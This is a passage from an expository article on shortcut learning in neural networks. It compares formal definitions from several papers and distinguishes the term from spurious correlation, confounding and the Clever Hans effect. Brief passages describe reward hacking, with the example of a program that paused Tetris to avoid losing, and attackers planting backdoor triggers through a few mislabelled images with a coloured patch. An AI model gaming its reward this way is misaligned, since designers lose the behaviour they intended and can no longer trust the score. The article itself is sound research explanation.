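Unlike the grass around a cow, an animal's coat is part of the animal. One of the main examples in the 2020 paper is a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues call texture an important attribute and say that relying on it is often enough to recognise an object, but they consider it a mistake to define an object by its texture alone and ignore its shape.

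This is a reasonable answer, but it complicates the division into intended features and shortcut features. Texture is both, and the shortcut lies in how much weight the network gives it. Nobody has said what the right weight would be. Pictures such as the cat with elephant skin don't help much to settle this, because they never occur in ordinary use and a person could reasonably say they show neither animal.

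Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the finding. They argue that the original experiment favoured texture, because the added texture covered the background as well as the object and also carried some colour and local shape. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time, rather than setting cues against each other, and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept. A standard network kept 80% when they smoothed away texture and 83% when they cut the image into a few large pieces and shuffled them, which destroys the overall outline. It kept only 28% when they shuffled smaller pieces, which destroys local shapes, while people kept 76%.

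So the network relied mostly on local shapes, such as parts of an outline. This undermines texture as the standard example, but it does not show that the network recognised objects as people do, since shuffling small pieces of the image hurt it much more than it hurt people. Newer networks kept up to 65%. The experiment is biased because Burgert and colleagues mostly chose images that a standard network had classified with the most confidence. Shuffling also creates false edges, which might themselves confuse a network.

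They also found that models for satellite images rely more on texture than models for ordinary photographs do, and that medical models rely more on colour. This doesn't look like a fault. Texture is a large part of what makes a forest recognisable from above, for example. Whether texture is a shortcut feature therefore depends on the task.

### Explanation or grouping

The preprint opens with Newton, whose law of gravitation explained the tides, the planets and falling objects at once. The comparison, which the published version leaves out, suggests that Geirhos and colleagues hoped to explain many failures, not just give them a common name. They are more careful about particular cases, writing that adversarial examples are "at least partly" a consequence of shortcut learning and that "some—but not all" problems of unfair decisions are linked to it.

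Adversarial examples are inputs with tiny changes, usually invisible to people, that make a network give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced them to patterns in the data that predict the label very well but are easy to disrupt. If that is right, these patterns fit the 2020 definition closely, because a network that uses them does well on an i.i.d. test and badly when somebody alters them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that the patterns become largely useless when networks learn by methods that don't use labels, and compares them to shortcuts specific to one method of training. It also reports that networks trained on data with these patterns removed are still vulnerable. It therefore still seems right to say that adversarial examples are "at least partly" a result of shortcut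 learning.

Reward hacking fits the definition less well. It occurs when a program that learns by trial and error earns its reward in a way its designers did not want, like the program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. Pausing works in any new game of Tetris, so the problem appears without any change of conditions. The fault is in the reward, which did not express what the designers wanted. Another of the paper's examples from the same field fits much better. Robots that train in a simulation often adapt to its peculiarities and then do badly in the real world. Varying the simulation's colours, textures and lighting helps, just as it helps to photograph cows in more places.

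Amazon's hiring tool learned from past decisions about applicants and came to prefer men. Removing applicants' names did not solve the problem, because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. If the past decisions favoured men, though, a rule that uses gender may also predict the company's next decisions accurately. It would then pass every test that treats the company's decisions as correct. The objection to such a tool is moral, and better test data would not answer it. Geirhos and colleagues partly recognise this in the published version, where they added a recommendation to ask whether a task should be solved at all before asking whether a network can solve it.

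Shortcut learning therefore explains some of these failures better than others. All they have in common is that a system did well by some measure without doing what people wanted. Underspecification covers a similar range of problems, and *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) suggests that it could unify shortcut learning, distribution shifts and adversarial robustness. Since both concepts can be applied to much the same list of problems, the list alone is not much evidence for either.

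A real explanation would also predict which rule a network will learn. Geirhos and colleagues write that networks "always learn the easiest possible solution to a problem". This is circular unless one can tell which solution is easiest before seeing what the network learns, which they say requires a better understanding of how architecture, data, loss and optimisation interact. Murali and colleagues measure ease by the number of layers a network needs before its answer settles. In the experiment with coats and dresses, this measure correctly predicted when the network would ignore the extra picture. But "always" is probably too strong, because D'Amour and colleagues found that networks can learn different shortcuts even when their training differs only in the random seed, which determines chance elements such as the initial weights.

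## Formal definitions since 2020

Geirhos and colleagues defined shortcuts in words and left some questions open, such as which tests count and what makes a feature part of the intended solution. Several groups have since written more exact definitions, using causal graphs, correlations or conditional probabilities. These definitions conflict even on the example of stars and moons, in which the stars always lay on one diagonal of the canvas and the moons on the other.

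### Causal paths that do not carry over

Epidemiologists often record what they know about a disease in a causal graph, where arrows run from causes to effects. Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, use such graphs to define shortcut features. In their example, a model detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays from four hospitals. COVID-19 makes parts of the lungs look cloudy, so an arrow runs from the disease to lung opacity. The disease also influences which hospital a patient goes to, because some of the four treat more COVID-19 patients. The hospitals print different watermarks on their X-rays, so arrows run from the disease to the hospital and from the hospital to the watermark. No arrow runs from the disease to the number of ribs, because COVID-19 does not affect it.

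Two variables are associated if an open path connects them. A path is a chain of arrows pointing in either direction, and it is open unless something blocks it. Studying patients from only one hospital would block the path from COVID-19 to the watermark, because the hospital would no longer vary. A collider, a variable that two arrows in the path point into, instead blocks the path unless researchers hold it or one of its effects constant.

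The three types of feature that Bellamy and colleagues describe in words can also be written in symbols. Let O be the set of open paths between a feature and the target in the training data, and K the set of paths that stay the same when the model is deployed.

- **Non-shortcut feature:** O ≠ ∅ and O ⊆ K. Every open path carries over to deployment, as with lung opacity.
- **Shortcut feature:** O ⊄ K. At least one open path does not carry over. A fifth hospital without watermarks breaks the path from COVID-19 to the watermark.
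- **Irrelevant feature:** O = ∅. No open path exists in training, as with the number of ribs.

Several structures can produce a shortcut. The target may affect the feature in training but not in deployment, as with the watermark. The two may share a cause in training only. If the training hospitals X-ray their frailest patients in bed, for instance, frailty leads both to pneumonia and to a different kind of image, but at a hospital that X-rays everyone in bed, frailty no longer affects the kind of image. Or the feature may affect the target in training only, as when a chemical makes workers ill until their factory gives them masks. Bellamy and colleagues add that paths with colliders could change between settings.

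In all these structures, a feature is a shortcut if the path between it and the target changes, whichever way the arrows point. A real cause of the target can therefore be a shortcut feature, and a feature with no effect on the target can be safe to use. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives an example of a safe feature. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. The brightness does not affect the tides, but the relationship is stable, so a model could predict the tides from it fairly well.

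In the cow and camel example, the species influences where the animal lives, and therefore what ground appears in the photograph. If the model will only classify photographs from the same sources, this causal path remains and the ground is not a shortcut feature. In the balanced test set, where half of each species stands on each background, the path is absent and the ground is a shortcut feature.

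The swapped set, with most cows on sand, is harder to classify because the species still influences the ground, but in the opposite direction. It is also unclear how to classify a fall in the share of cows on grass from 90% to just 80%. Bellamy and colleagues call their classification "qualitative" and "informal" because they do not define a conserved path quantitatively. Some threshold seems necessary, because if any change in a path's strength counted, the animal's shape would become a shortcut feature as soon as the photographs got blurrier.

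In the stars and moons example, if the shapes appear in random places in deployment, location is clearly a shortcut feature under this definition, because it was linked to shape only in the training images. This holds for every network, even the convolutional one that ignored location. Bellamy and colleagues expect a model to use every feature with an open path to the target, and the convolutional network is a counterexample.

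Because the definition leaves out the model, developers can apply it before they train anything. Bellamy and colleagues advise them to list the places where people will use the model, identify the features whose links to the label may break there, and remove those features from the data, for example by cropping out the watermarks. Cropping does not always work, because scanners from different manufacturers leave invisible traces in X-rays.

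They also argue that only causal knowledge can separate shortcut features from the others. This is slightly too strong, because comparing X-rays from several hospitals would show that the link between watermark and disease varies between them. But data from these hospitals cannot establish how another hospital marks its X-rays, so developers still need some outside knowledge.

### Relevant features and spurious correlations

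Another approach starts from the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a survey by David Steinmann and colleagues from December 2024, describes a task T as a mapping from input features to target features:

T: F_input → F_target

People then choose a subset F_relevant ⊆ F_input, the features that the intended solution uses. A function c gives the strength of the correlation between two features, from 0 to 1. A correlation c(f_i, f_j) is spurious if f_j is a target feature and f_i is not in F_relevant. A shortcut exists when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

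For cows and camels, F_relevant contains the animal's characteristics but not the ground. With 45 of the 50 cows on grass and 45 of the 50 camels on sand, the usual correlation coefficient between ground and species is 0.8. This correlation is spurious, and a network that uses it has learned a shortcut, whether or not the correlation holds in deployment.

Steinmann and colleagues distinguish two origins of spurious correlations. World-induced correlations exist in reality, such as the one between cows and grass. Sampling-induced correlations come from how people collected the data. If every waterbird photograph in a collection carried the photographer's signature and no landbird photograph did, the signature would predict the label only in that collection. Sampling-induced correlations are usually accidental, but an attacker can create one by adding a few mislabelled images with a small coloured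 patch, so that the trained model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the patch appears. Researchers also deliberately build correlations into datasets to test for shortcuts.

The two kinds have different remedies. A random sample of the world's birds would remove the link with the signature, but a random sample of the world's cows would still show many of them on grass. A single correlation can also have both origins. If 70% of cows stood on grass but 90% of cow photographs showed grass because photographers liked meadows, better sampling would remove only part of the correlation.

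The stars and moons example fits the definition less neatly. The experimenters chose the locations, so the correlation is sampling-induced and deliberate, but there is no real population of stars and moons to compare the sample with. Another difficulty is that c compares features in pairs. If the stars are split evenly between the top right and bottom left quarters, half are on the left and half on the right, and the same is true of the moons. Neither horizontal nor vertical position is therefore correlated with the label, although together they determine it completely. The correlation appears only if "which diagonal" counts as a feature. Steinmann and colleagues allow such higher-level features, so their definition can cover the case, but only if someone identifies the right feature first.

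Steinmann and colleagues disagree with another survey about perfect correlations. In *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) define a spurious correlation ⟨y, a⟩ as an association between a label y and an attribute a that is "non-predictive" of the label, where a occurs with more than one label. (Steinmann and colleagues cite an earlier version under the name of Wenqian Ye, one of the lead authors.) Grass meets this condition because it appears behind 45 cows and 5 camels. If all the cows stood on grass and all the camels on sand, grass would occur with only one label, and the correlation would no longer count as spurious. Location in the stars-and-moons example doesn't count either, since no moon ever appeared in a quarter of the image where stars appeared.

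Steinmann and colleagues rightly object that the strength of a correlation should not determine whether it is spurious. A perfect correlation is the most dangerous kind, because the training data contain no example that contradicts it. "Non-predictive" is also a strange word for grass, which predicts the label 90% of the time. Jiang and colleagues later explain that models rely on a spurious attribute because its signal is more immediately predictive. Jiang and colleagues' definition suits training methods that try to improve accuracy on the worst group, such as cows on sand, because those methods need at least a few examples from that group.

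### Measuring what a model relies on

*When Listening Becomes Easier*, the October 2026 paper about robots, gives a way to measure a model's reliance on a feature, which Steinmann and colleagues do not define. Let T be the task in the instruction, U the visual information the robot needs, Z an irrelevant object in view and A the action. The intended policy, or rule for choosing actions, is π(A | U, T), while a shortcut policy is π(A | U, Z). In training, each task goes with a particular object, so I(T; Z) > 0, meaning that the object gives information about the task. The researchers then combine the instruction for one task with the object that accompanied another in training. They call the frequency with which the robot attempts the object's task the shortcut rate.

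The equivalent test for cows and camels is to show a classifier cows on sand and camels on grass. The background rule would label every photograph by its background, giving a shortcut rate of 100%. The animal rule would have a shortcut rate of 15%, the same as its usual error rate, because with only two possible labels every mistake matches the background. The measure works better for robots, because a robot can also fail in other ways, such as dropping the object.

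Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, also use conflicting cues but compare two examples at a time. Their paper, from May 2026, treats a feature V as a function that takes as many distinct values as there are labels. A core feature divides the examples exactly as the true labels do. For any two inputs X and X′,

δ(V(X), V(X′)) = δ(Y(X), Y(X′))

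where Y is the true label and δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise.

They define a shortcut feature only relative to another feature and for a given model. To compare a feature α with a feature β, they collect all pairs of examples that differ in α but agree in β, and call this set Ω_α. The set Ω_β contains the pairs that differ in β but agree in α. For each set, they calculate

S_k(f) = average over Ω_k of [δ(f(X), f(X′)) − δ(Y(X), Y(X′))]

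where f is the model and k is α or β. The score is negative if the model gives different answers to examples that should have the same label, and positive if it gives the same answer to examples that should have different labels. The feature α is a shortcut relative to β if S_α(f) < S_β(f), and the size of the gap measures the model's shortcut bias.

Let α be the ground and β the species. Ω_ground contains pairs such as a cow on grass and a cow on sand, which should get the same answer. Ω_species contains pairs such as a cow and a camel on the same sand, which should get different answers. The table gives the expected scores for three rules, assuming the animal rule's mistakes are independent of one another.

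| Rule | S_ground | S_species | Is the ground a shortcut relative to species? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background rule | −1 | +1 | Yes |
| Perfect recognition of species | 0 | 0 | No |
| Animal rule, right 85% of the time | −0.255 | +0.255 | Yes |

The last row shows that the definition does not separate reliance on a feature from ordinary error. The animal rule never uses the ground, but the ground still counts as a shortcut feature because the rule sometimes gives two cows different answers for reasons unrelated to the ground. When β is a core feature, S_α can never be positive and S_β can never be negative, so any mistakes on these pairs create a gap.

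This weakens one of the paper's theorems. Li, Gai and Zhang prove that if a core feature exists and a model's accuracy is strictly between 0 and 1, some shortcut feature must exist relative to the core feature. They conclude that existing models almost inevitably face a risk of shortcut learning. But in a two-class problem, a model's own answer usually takes two values and so qualifies as a feature. Wherever the model is wrong, this feature conflicts with the core feature and the model follows this feature instead, so it counts as a shortcut. The theorem is true, but it adds little to the fact that imperfect models make mistakes.

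For the stars and moons, the result depends on which images the comparison includes. In the training images, shape and location always agree, so no conflicting pairs exist and the scores are undefined. Location also meets the definition of a core feature in these images. Once the comparison includes images with random locations, location is a shortcut relative to shape for a network that relies on location, but not for the convolutional network, which made no mistakes. Distinguishing between the two networks is an advantage over the definition by Bellamy and colleagues, which classifies location the same way for both. But somebody still has to decide which images to include, which is much like choosing the relevant o.o.d. tests.

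Li, Gai and Zhang also describe shortcuts as easy to learn, but nothing in their formula measures ease. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, start from ease instead. The neural tangent kernel K describes how much a training step on one example changes a network's answers to others. They define a feature as an eigenfunction of this kernel, a pattern φ across the inputs for which

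Kφ = λφ

Networks learn patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. Lim and colleagues found that, in linear networks, shortcut features have larger eigenvalues when the shortcut comes from groups of unequal size, such as 90 photographs with the usual background and 10 with an unusual one. A large eigenvalue alone cannot define a shortcut, because the intended feature may also be easy to learn.

### Information beyond the core feature

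In November 2026, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, published a definition based on conditional independence. It divides the input z into a core part and a spurious part, z = (z_core, z_spurious), and imposes one condition on the training data and another on deployment:

Training: z_spurious and y are dependent, given z_core

Deployment: z_spurious and y are independent, given z_core

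During training, the spurious feature adds information about the target y beyond what the core feature provides, but during deployment it adds none. Shortcut learning means that a model relies on the spurious feature.

The cow and camel example meets both conditions if training is followed by the balanced test. In training, the ground helps identify the animal even when its shape has already been judged, because shape is right only 85% of the time. In the balanced set, the ground adds no information beyond shape.

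The stars and moons example does not meet the training condition, because shape completely determines the label and location gives no further information about it. By this definition, location is not a spurious feature and the network that relied on it did not learn a shortcut, even though Geirhos and colleagues used this experiment to illustrate the concept.

This gap in the definition is large. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) argues that existing theory can explain why classifiers use a spurious feature when the intended one is not informative enough. The harder question is why they also do so when the intended feature predicts the label perfectly, which the paper considers common in practice. Tanaka and colleagues' definition excludes all of these cases. One possible fix is to compare the spurious feature with what the network has extracted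 from the core feature, instead of with the core feature itself. For example, location adds information for a network that cannot yet recognise shapes. But the definition would then depend on the network and even on how long it had been trained.

The deployment condition is also a problem if a correlation reverses. In the swapped set, the ground is as informative as before, because anyone who knew about the swap could read sand as "cow" and be right 90% of the time, which is better than using shape. The ground therefore still adds information beyond shape, so it is not spurious under the definition, even though the background rule fails badly on this set. The same happens if the correlation weakens without disappearing.

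Tanaka and colleagues themselves illustrate shortcut learning with a correlation that reverses, but their example fits the definition. In their diagram, the core feature misclassifies two training points but classifies every test point correctly, so the reversed feature adds no further information about the test labels. The definition fails on a reversal only when the core feature is imperfect in deployment, as the animal's shape is.

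Their experiment is closer to what the definition describes. An optimisation algorithm searches for the lowest value of a mathematical function by trying one input after another. Different algorithms suit different functions, so engineers train models to predict from a sample of a function's values which algorithm will do best. Some algorithms use only the order of the values, so they behave identically when the values change but their order doesn't, for example when 1, 2 and 10 become 1, 5 and 6. A model that predicts how such algorithms perform should therefore also use only the order.

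Tanaka and colleagues turned this into a test they call the Rubber Ruler Test. They trained a model on 2,400 problems, made from 24 standard functions, to predict how often one order-based algorithm would beat another. The model received 59 features of each problem, calculated from 500 sampled points. Stretching the values changes 23 of these features and leaves the other 36 unchanged. They tested the model on 240 new problems from the same 24 functions, before and after stretching.

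R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. With all 59 features, the model's R² fell from 0.85 to 0.23 after stretching. With only the 36 unaffected features, it was 0.45 both before and after. Stretching did not change the correct answers, so the fall shows that the model used information that the algorithms ignore, even though it also had the unaffected features.

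This is stronger evidence than most o.o.d. tests provide, because the tasks did not become harder in any way that affected the algorithms. With four other random ways of stretching, R² was even lower, between −0.04 and 0.13. But the direct evidence comes from one pair of algorithms, and the comparison with the 0.45 model became inconclusive when the statistical analysis allowed for a different choice of functions.

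The experiment also shows how hard it is to divide real inputs into z_core and z_spurious. Tanaka and colleagues recalculated all the features from the ranks of the values, which stretching cannot change, and R² was 0.66 both before and after stretching. This is well above 0.45, so the 23 affected features had contained both useful information about the order of the values and misleading information about their size. The spurious feature is only part of what those 23 features contain, so one cannot remove it alone by deleting columns.

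Another result fits the deployment condition. When Tanaka and colleagues added stretched copies of the training problems, a model with both the original and the rank-based features reached 0.69 on stretched problems, and a model with ranks alone reached 0.66. In one of their statistical checks, this difference was indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that the sizes of the values add little or nothing to the ranks after stretching.

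### Why there is no unified definition

All of these definitions refer to data, but they differ in whether they also refer to a model, to people's intentions or to deployment. The last two columns of the table apply them to two networks: one that has learned to use location and is then given inputs with random locations, and one that has learned the background rule and is then given inputs with swapped backgrounds.

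| Definition | Model | Intention | Deployment | Is location a shortcut? | Is the ground a shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellamy and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Steinmann and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jiang and colleagues (spurious correlation) | No | Implicitly | No | No | Yes |
| Li, Gai and Zhang | Yes | Through the labels | Through the choice of examples | Yes | Yes |
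| Tanaka and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

The definition by Steinmann and colleagues gives the most sensible results, partly because the user has to make the hardest decisions, namely which features are relevant and what counts as evidence that a model relies on one. The definition by Li, Gai and Zhang gives the same results for these two networks and needs no list of relevant features, but it also counts the animal rule as using the ground.

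In a May 2026 paper, Li, Gai and Zhang write that the field still lacks a unified, formal definition because three groups of researchers define shortcuts differently. Those who study out-of-distribution generalisation use the 2020 definition. Causal researchers define a shortcut by its non-causal link to the label (the paper cites Bellamy and colleagues), and robustness researchers define it as a feature that an adversary can easily disrupt (the paper cites Ilyas and colleagues).

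Their description of the causal approach is not quite accurate, because Bellamy and colleagues allow a shortcut feature to be a cause of the target. Still, the three approaches classify features differently. For example, tiny changes to the pixels cannot move a star across the canvas, so the star's location is a robust feature even though it fails an o.o.d. test. Li, Gai and Zhang argue that in all three approaches, a shortcut is easy to learn and relying on it alone does not solve the task.

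Bell and Wang found a similar variety in the wider literature. They recorded the reasons that 287 machine learning papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts gave for calling a correlation spurious. Many papers gave more than one. The most common reason was that the correlation did not generalise to new data (44%), followed by irrelevance to the task (36%), harm to people (28%) and that a human would not use it (18%). Only 4% used a causal definition, the standard one in statistics.

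These definitions differ partly because people use them to make different decisions. A hospital that wants to clean its X-ray data before training a model needs a definition that refers to deployment but not to the model, which doesn't exist yet. To explain why one network fails on random locations and another doesn't, a researcher needs a definition that refers to the network.

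## How the term differs from spurious correlation, confounding and the Clever Hans effect

Many authors treat these terms as synonyms. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), for example, write in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* that the effect is "also referred to as spurious correlations and shortcut learning". This is often harmless, but each term covers some cases that the others do not.

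### Spurious correlations and overfitting

A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and it becomes a shortcut only if a model learns to rely on it. In the experiment by Murali and colleagues, the aeroplanes were spuriously correlated with the label, but the network did not use them and so learned no shortcut.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) describe "spurious" and "shortcut" as largely synonymous, but note that researchers often use "spurious" for features that got into a badly built dataset by accident and "shortcut" for features that a model easily learns to rely on.

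Statisticians use "spurious" for any correlation that is not causal, including one that arises by chance. Bell and Wang illustrate this with the phase of the moon and air quality, which are correlated in one sample but not in a new one. A model that relied on a chance correlation would overfit and fail an i.i.d. test. A model that relies on a shortcut passes this test because the correlation behind the shortcut also holds in new data from the same source.

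A network can use a shortcut and memorise examples at the same time. Steinmann and colleagues point out that very large networks may memorise the training examples that lack the shortcut feature. Such a network could use grass to classify most cows and memorise the few that stand on sand. It would then make no mistakes in training, so further training would do little to make it learn the animal's shape.

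### Confounders

In causal analysis, a confounder is a common cause of two variables. Steinmann and colleagues explain this with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. They assume that a bird's characteristics determine both its habitat and its group, which makes the background correlate with the label. The characteristics are therefore the confounder, but they are also the core feature, which the network should use. The shortcut feature is the background.

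Many machine learning papers instead call the background the confounder. In their survey, Steinmann and colleagues ask authors to say "shortcut" in such cases and to keep "confounder" for its causal meaning. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) cite the survey but still give each image a "confounder label", which records, for example, whether the image has a watermark.

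A shortcut can also exist without a confounder. Steinmann and colleagues give the chain

A → B → C

where A causes B and B causes C. A model can predict B from C, or C from A, and either prediction may fail after an intervention. They write that C becomes an unreliable guide to B when somebody intervenes on B. This looks like a slip, because C would normally change along with B. The clearer failure comes when somebody changes C directly.

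The X-ray example of Bellamy and colleagues has such a chain, from COVID-19 to the hospital to the watermark. A network that uses the watermark to detect the disease will fail if the hospital stops printing the watermark, even though the disease and the watermark have no common cause.

### The Clever Hans effect

"Clever Hans effect" is mostly another name for shortcut learning. It is popular among researchers who study explanations of a model's decisions, such as heatmaps of the parts of an image that influenced the answer. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) recommends using such explanations to find "Clever Hans" predictors, and one of its examples is a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright sign.

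The term "Clever Hans effect" emphasizes right answers reached for the wrong reasons, so it also suits cases without training labels. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied a program that inspects factory products for defects. It stores pictures of undamaged products and measures how much the pixels of a new picture differ from theirs. Because none of the stored pictures showed damage, nothing in them could correlate with it.

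The program found defects well, but it relied partly on fine detail in the background. When Kauffmann and colleagues resized the pictures with a better method, which smooths out such detail, the share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. They attribute the problem more to how the program measures differences than to the data. The term "shortcut" covers this case, since Doersch and colleagues first used it for networks that trained without labels, but "spurious correlation with the label" does not.

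### Simplicity bias and distribution shift

Simplicity bias is a proposed cause of shortcut learning. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* supports this by proving that a simple cue suppresses a more complex intended feature in a small network when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible.

Simplicity bias does no harm if the simplest feature is the intended one, as when a network sorts ripe tomatoes from green ones by colour. Shortcuts can also have other causes. In the invented example of cows and camels, the background rule was right more often than the animal rule, so training would favour it even without a preference for simple rules. Steinmann and colleagues note that models sometimes learn a shortcut that is no easier than the intended solution.

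Distribution shift, a change in the data between training and use, exposes shortcuts. It can also cause failures unrelated to shortcuts, such as when thick fog makes objects hard to recognize.

### Wrong labels

Shortcut learning is different from learning from wrong labels. In the stars and moons experiment, every label was correct, and the network still learned to use location.

Random mistakes in the labels do not create a shortcut either. Suppose someone labels the 100 photographs of cows and camels and has a 10% chance of getting each one wrong. On average, the background rule then agrees with 82% of the labels instead of 90%, and the animal rule with 78% instead of 85%. The mistakes therefore do not make the background more useful.

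Mistakes that depend on a feature are different. Suppose a hurried labeller goes by the ground and labels the 5 cows on sand "camels" and the 5 camels on grass "cows". There are still about 10 wrong labels, and the animal rule still agrees with 78% of all labels. But the background rule now agrees with 100%, and it would also get 100% on an i.i.d. test set that the same person had labelled. Steinmann and colleagues list measurement errors among the sources of unintended correlations for this kind of reason.

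### Adversarial examples, planted triggers and reward hacking

Researchers disagree about whether some other failures are cases of shortcut learning. Ilyas and colleagues traced adversarial examples to fragile but predictive patterns. As part of their evidence, they altered pictures almost invisibly so that a network classified each one as the next category on a list, then labelled the picture with that category. Every label looked wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these pictures did better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled ones, so the alterations must have contained real information about the categories.

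Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, replicated this experiment but argue that it explains only some adversarial examples. To tell the kinds apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random seeds. If an alteration also changes the copies' outputs, it has probably changed a pattern that predicts the label. If it changes only the attacked network's output, they call it an "adversarial bug", meaning a flaw specific to that network.

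On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, weak attacks often produced bugs, while stronger ones mostly changed predictive patterns. Crawford and colleagues made examples designed not to fool the other copies. Ordinary changes such as flipping, cropping or slightly rotating these pictures restored the original answer about 86% of the time, while standard adversarial examples kept their false answer about 95% of the time.

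On this account, adversarial examples that exploit predictive patterns are a result of shortcut learning, and bugs are not. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) equates reliance on such patterns with shortcut learning and describes an emerging consensus that shortcut learning explains adversarial vulnerability. The bugs suggest that it explains only part of that vulnerability. However, the test would count a shortcut as a bug if only one copy of the network had learned it, and D'Amour and colleagues found that networks can learn different shortcuts when only their seeds differ. Crawford and colleagues accept that their method may not work where training runs vary a lot.

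Planted triggers, also called backdoors, are closer to ordinary shortcuts. For example, a coloured patch can make a network give an attacker's chosen answer. Such a backdoor fits the 2020 definition because the network passes an i.i.d. test on clean pictures but fails on pictures with the patch.

However, a network with a backdoor behaves normally without the patch that triggers it, whereas a network that recognises cows by grass fails when the grass is removed. Developers can use similar methods to mark a model as their own. Steinmann and colleagues count such marks among harmless, deliberate shortcuts, but it is hard to call the model's response to the mark unintended when the owner wants it.

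Reward hacking is the weakest candidate for a synonym of shortcut learning. Geirhos and colleagues describe it as the use of shortcuts in the reward function, and Pathak and colleagues list it among the causes of the Clever Hans effect. One way to distinguish it from shortcut learning is by whether the failure could ever worsen the score used in training. A classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows gets a high loss when it has to label cows on a beach, but the program that paused Tetris to avoid losing would always keep its good score.

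### Other technical meanings of "shortcut"

Some uses of the word in machine learning have little or nothing to do with shortcut learning:

- A shortcut connection, or skip connection, carries the output of one layer of a network past the next layers to a later one. It is part of the network's structure and is unrelated to shortcut learning, so Bell and Wang had to remove papers about it from their survey.
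- A shortcut model generates an image in one or a few steps, where similar programs remove noise in many small steps. Frans, Hafner and colleagues (2024), in *One Step Diffusion via Shortcut Models*, trained theirs so that one large step has the same result as two steps of half the size. The name was still in use in December 2025, when Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) published *On the Design of One-step Diffusion via Shortcutting Flow Paths*. This meaning is also unrelated, because the large step is what the designers want.
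- A shortcut to an automaton is a way for a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to reproduce a long step-by-step process with far fewer layers than the process has steps. This can be a perfectly correct solution, but it becomes a shortcut in the 2020 sense if the network learns it only partly.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of such partial learning. The task is to determine whether a string contains an even number of 1s. A step-by-step program switches between "even" and "odd" at each 1. A transformer can instead count all the 1s at once and look up whether the total is even. In the paper's tests, transformers did well on familiar strings but got worse when the number of 1s was unusual for the training data, probably because they had not learned whether those totals were even.

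Reasoning shortcuts are the most closely related concept. They occur in neuro-symbolic systems, in which a network recognises concepts in an image and a fixed set of logical rules turns them into a decision. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The network can mislabel every pedestrian as a red light, and the car will still stop every time. If someone then adds a rule that lets the car proceed in an emergency when no pedestrian is present, the car may drive at people.

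As with any shortcut, the answer is right but reached in an unintended way. However, pedestrians and red lights need not be correlated in the training images. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rules, and here the first rule stays the same if the two concepts are swapped. As long as that is the only rule, new photographs would not expose the mistake, because the car would stop correctly in all of them. This resembles Noroozi and Favaro's older use of "shortcut", where the problem arose when researchers reused a network for another task.

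Specialists differ on how reasoning shortcuts relate to spurious correlations. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) say in *Right for the Right Reasons* that reasoning shortcuts exploit spurious correlations, while Marconato and colleagues contrast them with shortcuts that come from correlations between low-level features and labels. Jiang and Bansal (2019) used "reasoning shortcuts" in a different sense, for shortcuts that involve matching words in a text.

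### A divided vocabulary

Delzer and Bender call the field "terminologically fractured" and write that researchers mostly cite work from their own community. The communities they name include those working on shortcut learning, simplicity bias, the Clever Hans effect and invariant risk minimisation (the approach of Arjovsky and colleagues). This is an informed judgement, which they do not support with a count of citations.

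Steinmann and colleagues compared seven earlier surveys and found that each covered work under only one term. Five used "shortcut", one used "spurious correlation" and one used "confounder". Bell and Wang searched for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", so they could easily have missed papers that use only the term "Clever Hans".

The division may also affect which methods researchers compare. Delzer and Bender knew of no standard benchmark suite that included two promising correction methods from research on explanations, which is one reason they ran their own comparison. Timing partly explains the omission, since some of the suites date from 2021 and the two methods from 2023 and 2024.

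## Why networks prefer some features to others

In the invented example of cows and camels, the background identifies the animal in 90% of the training photographs and the animal's shape does so in 85%. A network that follows the background when the two conflict is therefore making the best use of its training data. If the two cues err independently, the background is right in about 61% of conflicts. Any method that fits the data well will learn this shortcut, so explaining it doesn't require a theory of neural networks.

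Now suppose the animal's shape is right 95% of the time. When the shape and the background disagree, the shape is then right about 68% of the time, so the best predictor follows the shape. A network that still follows the background loses accuracy even on photographs like those it trained on, so the statistics of the data cannot explain its preference.

### Predictivity and availability

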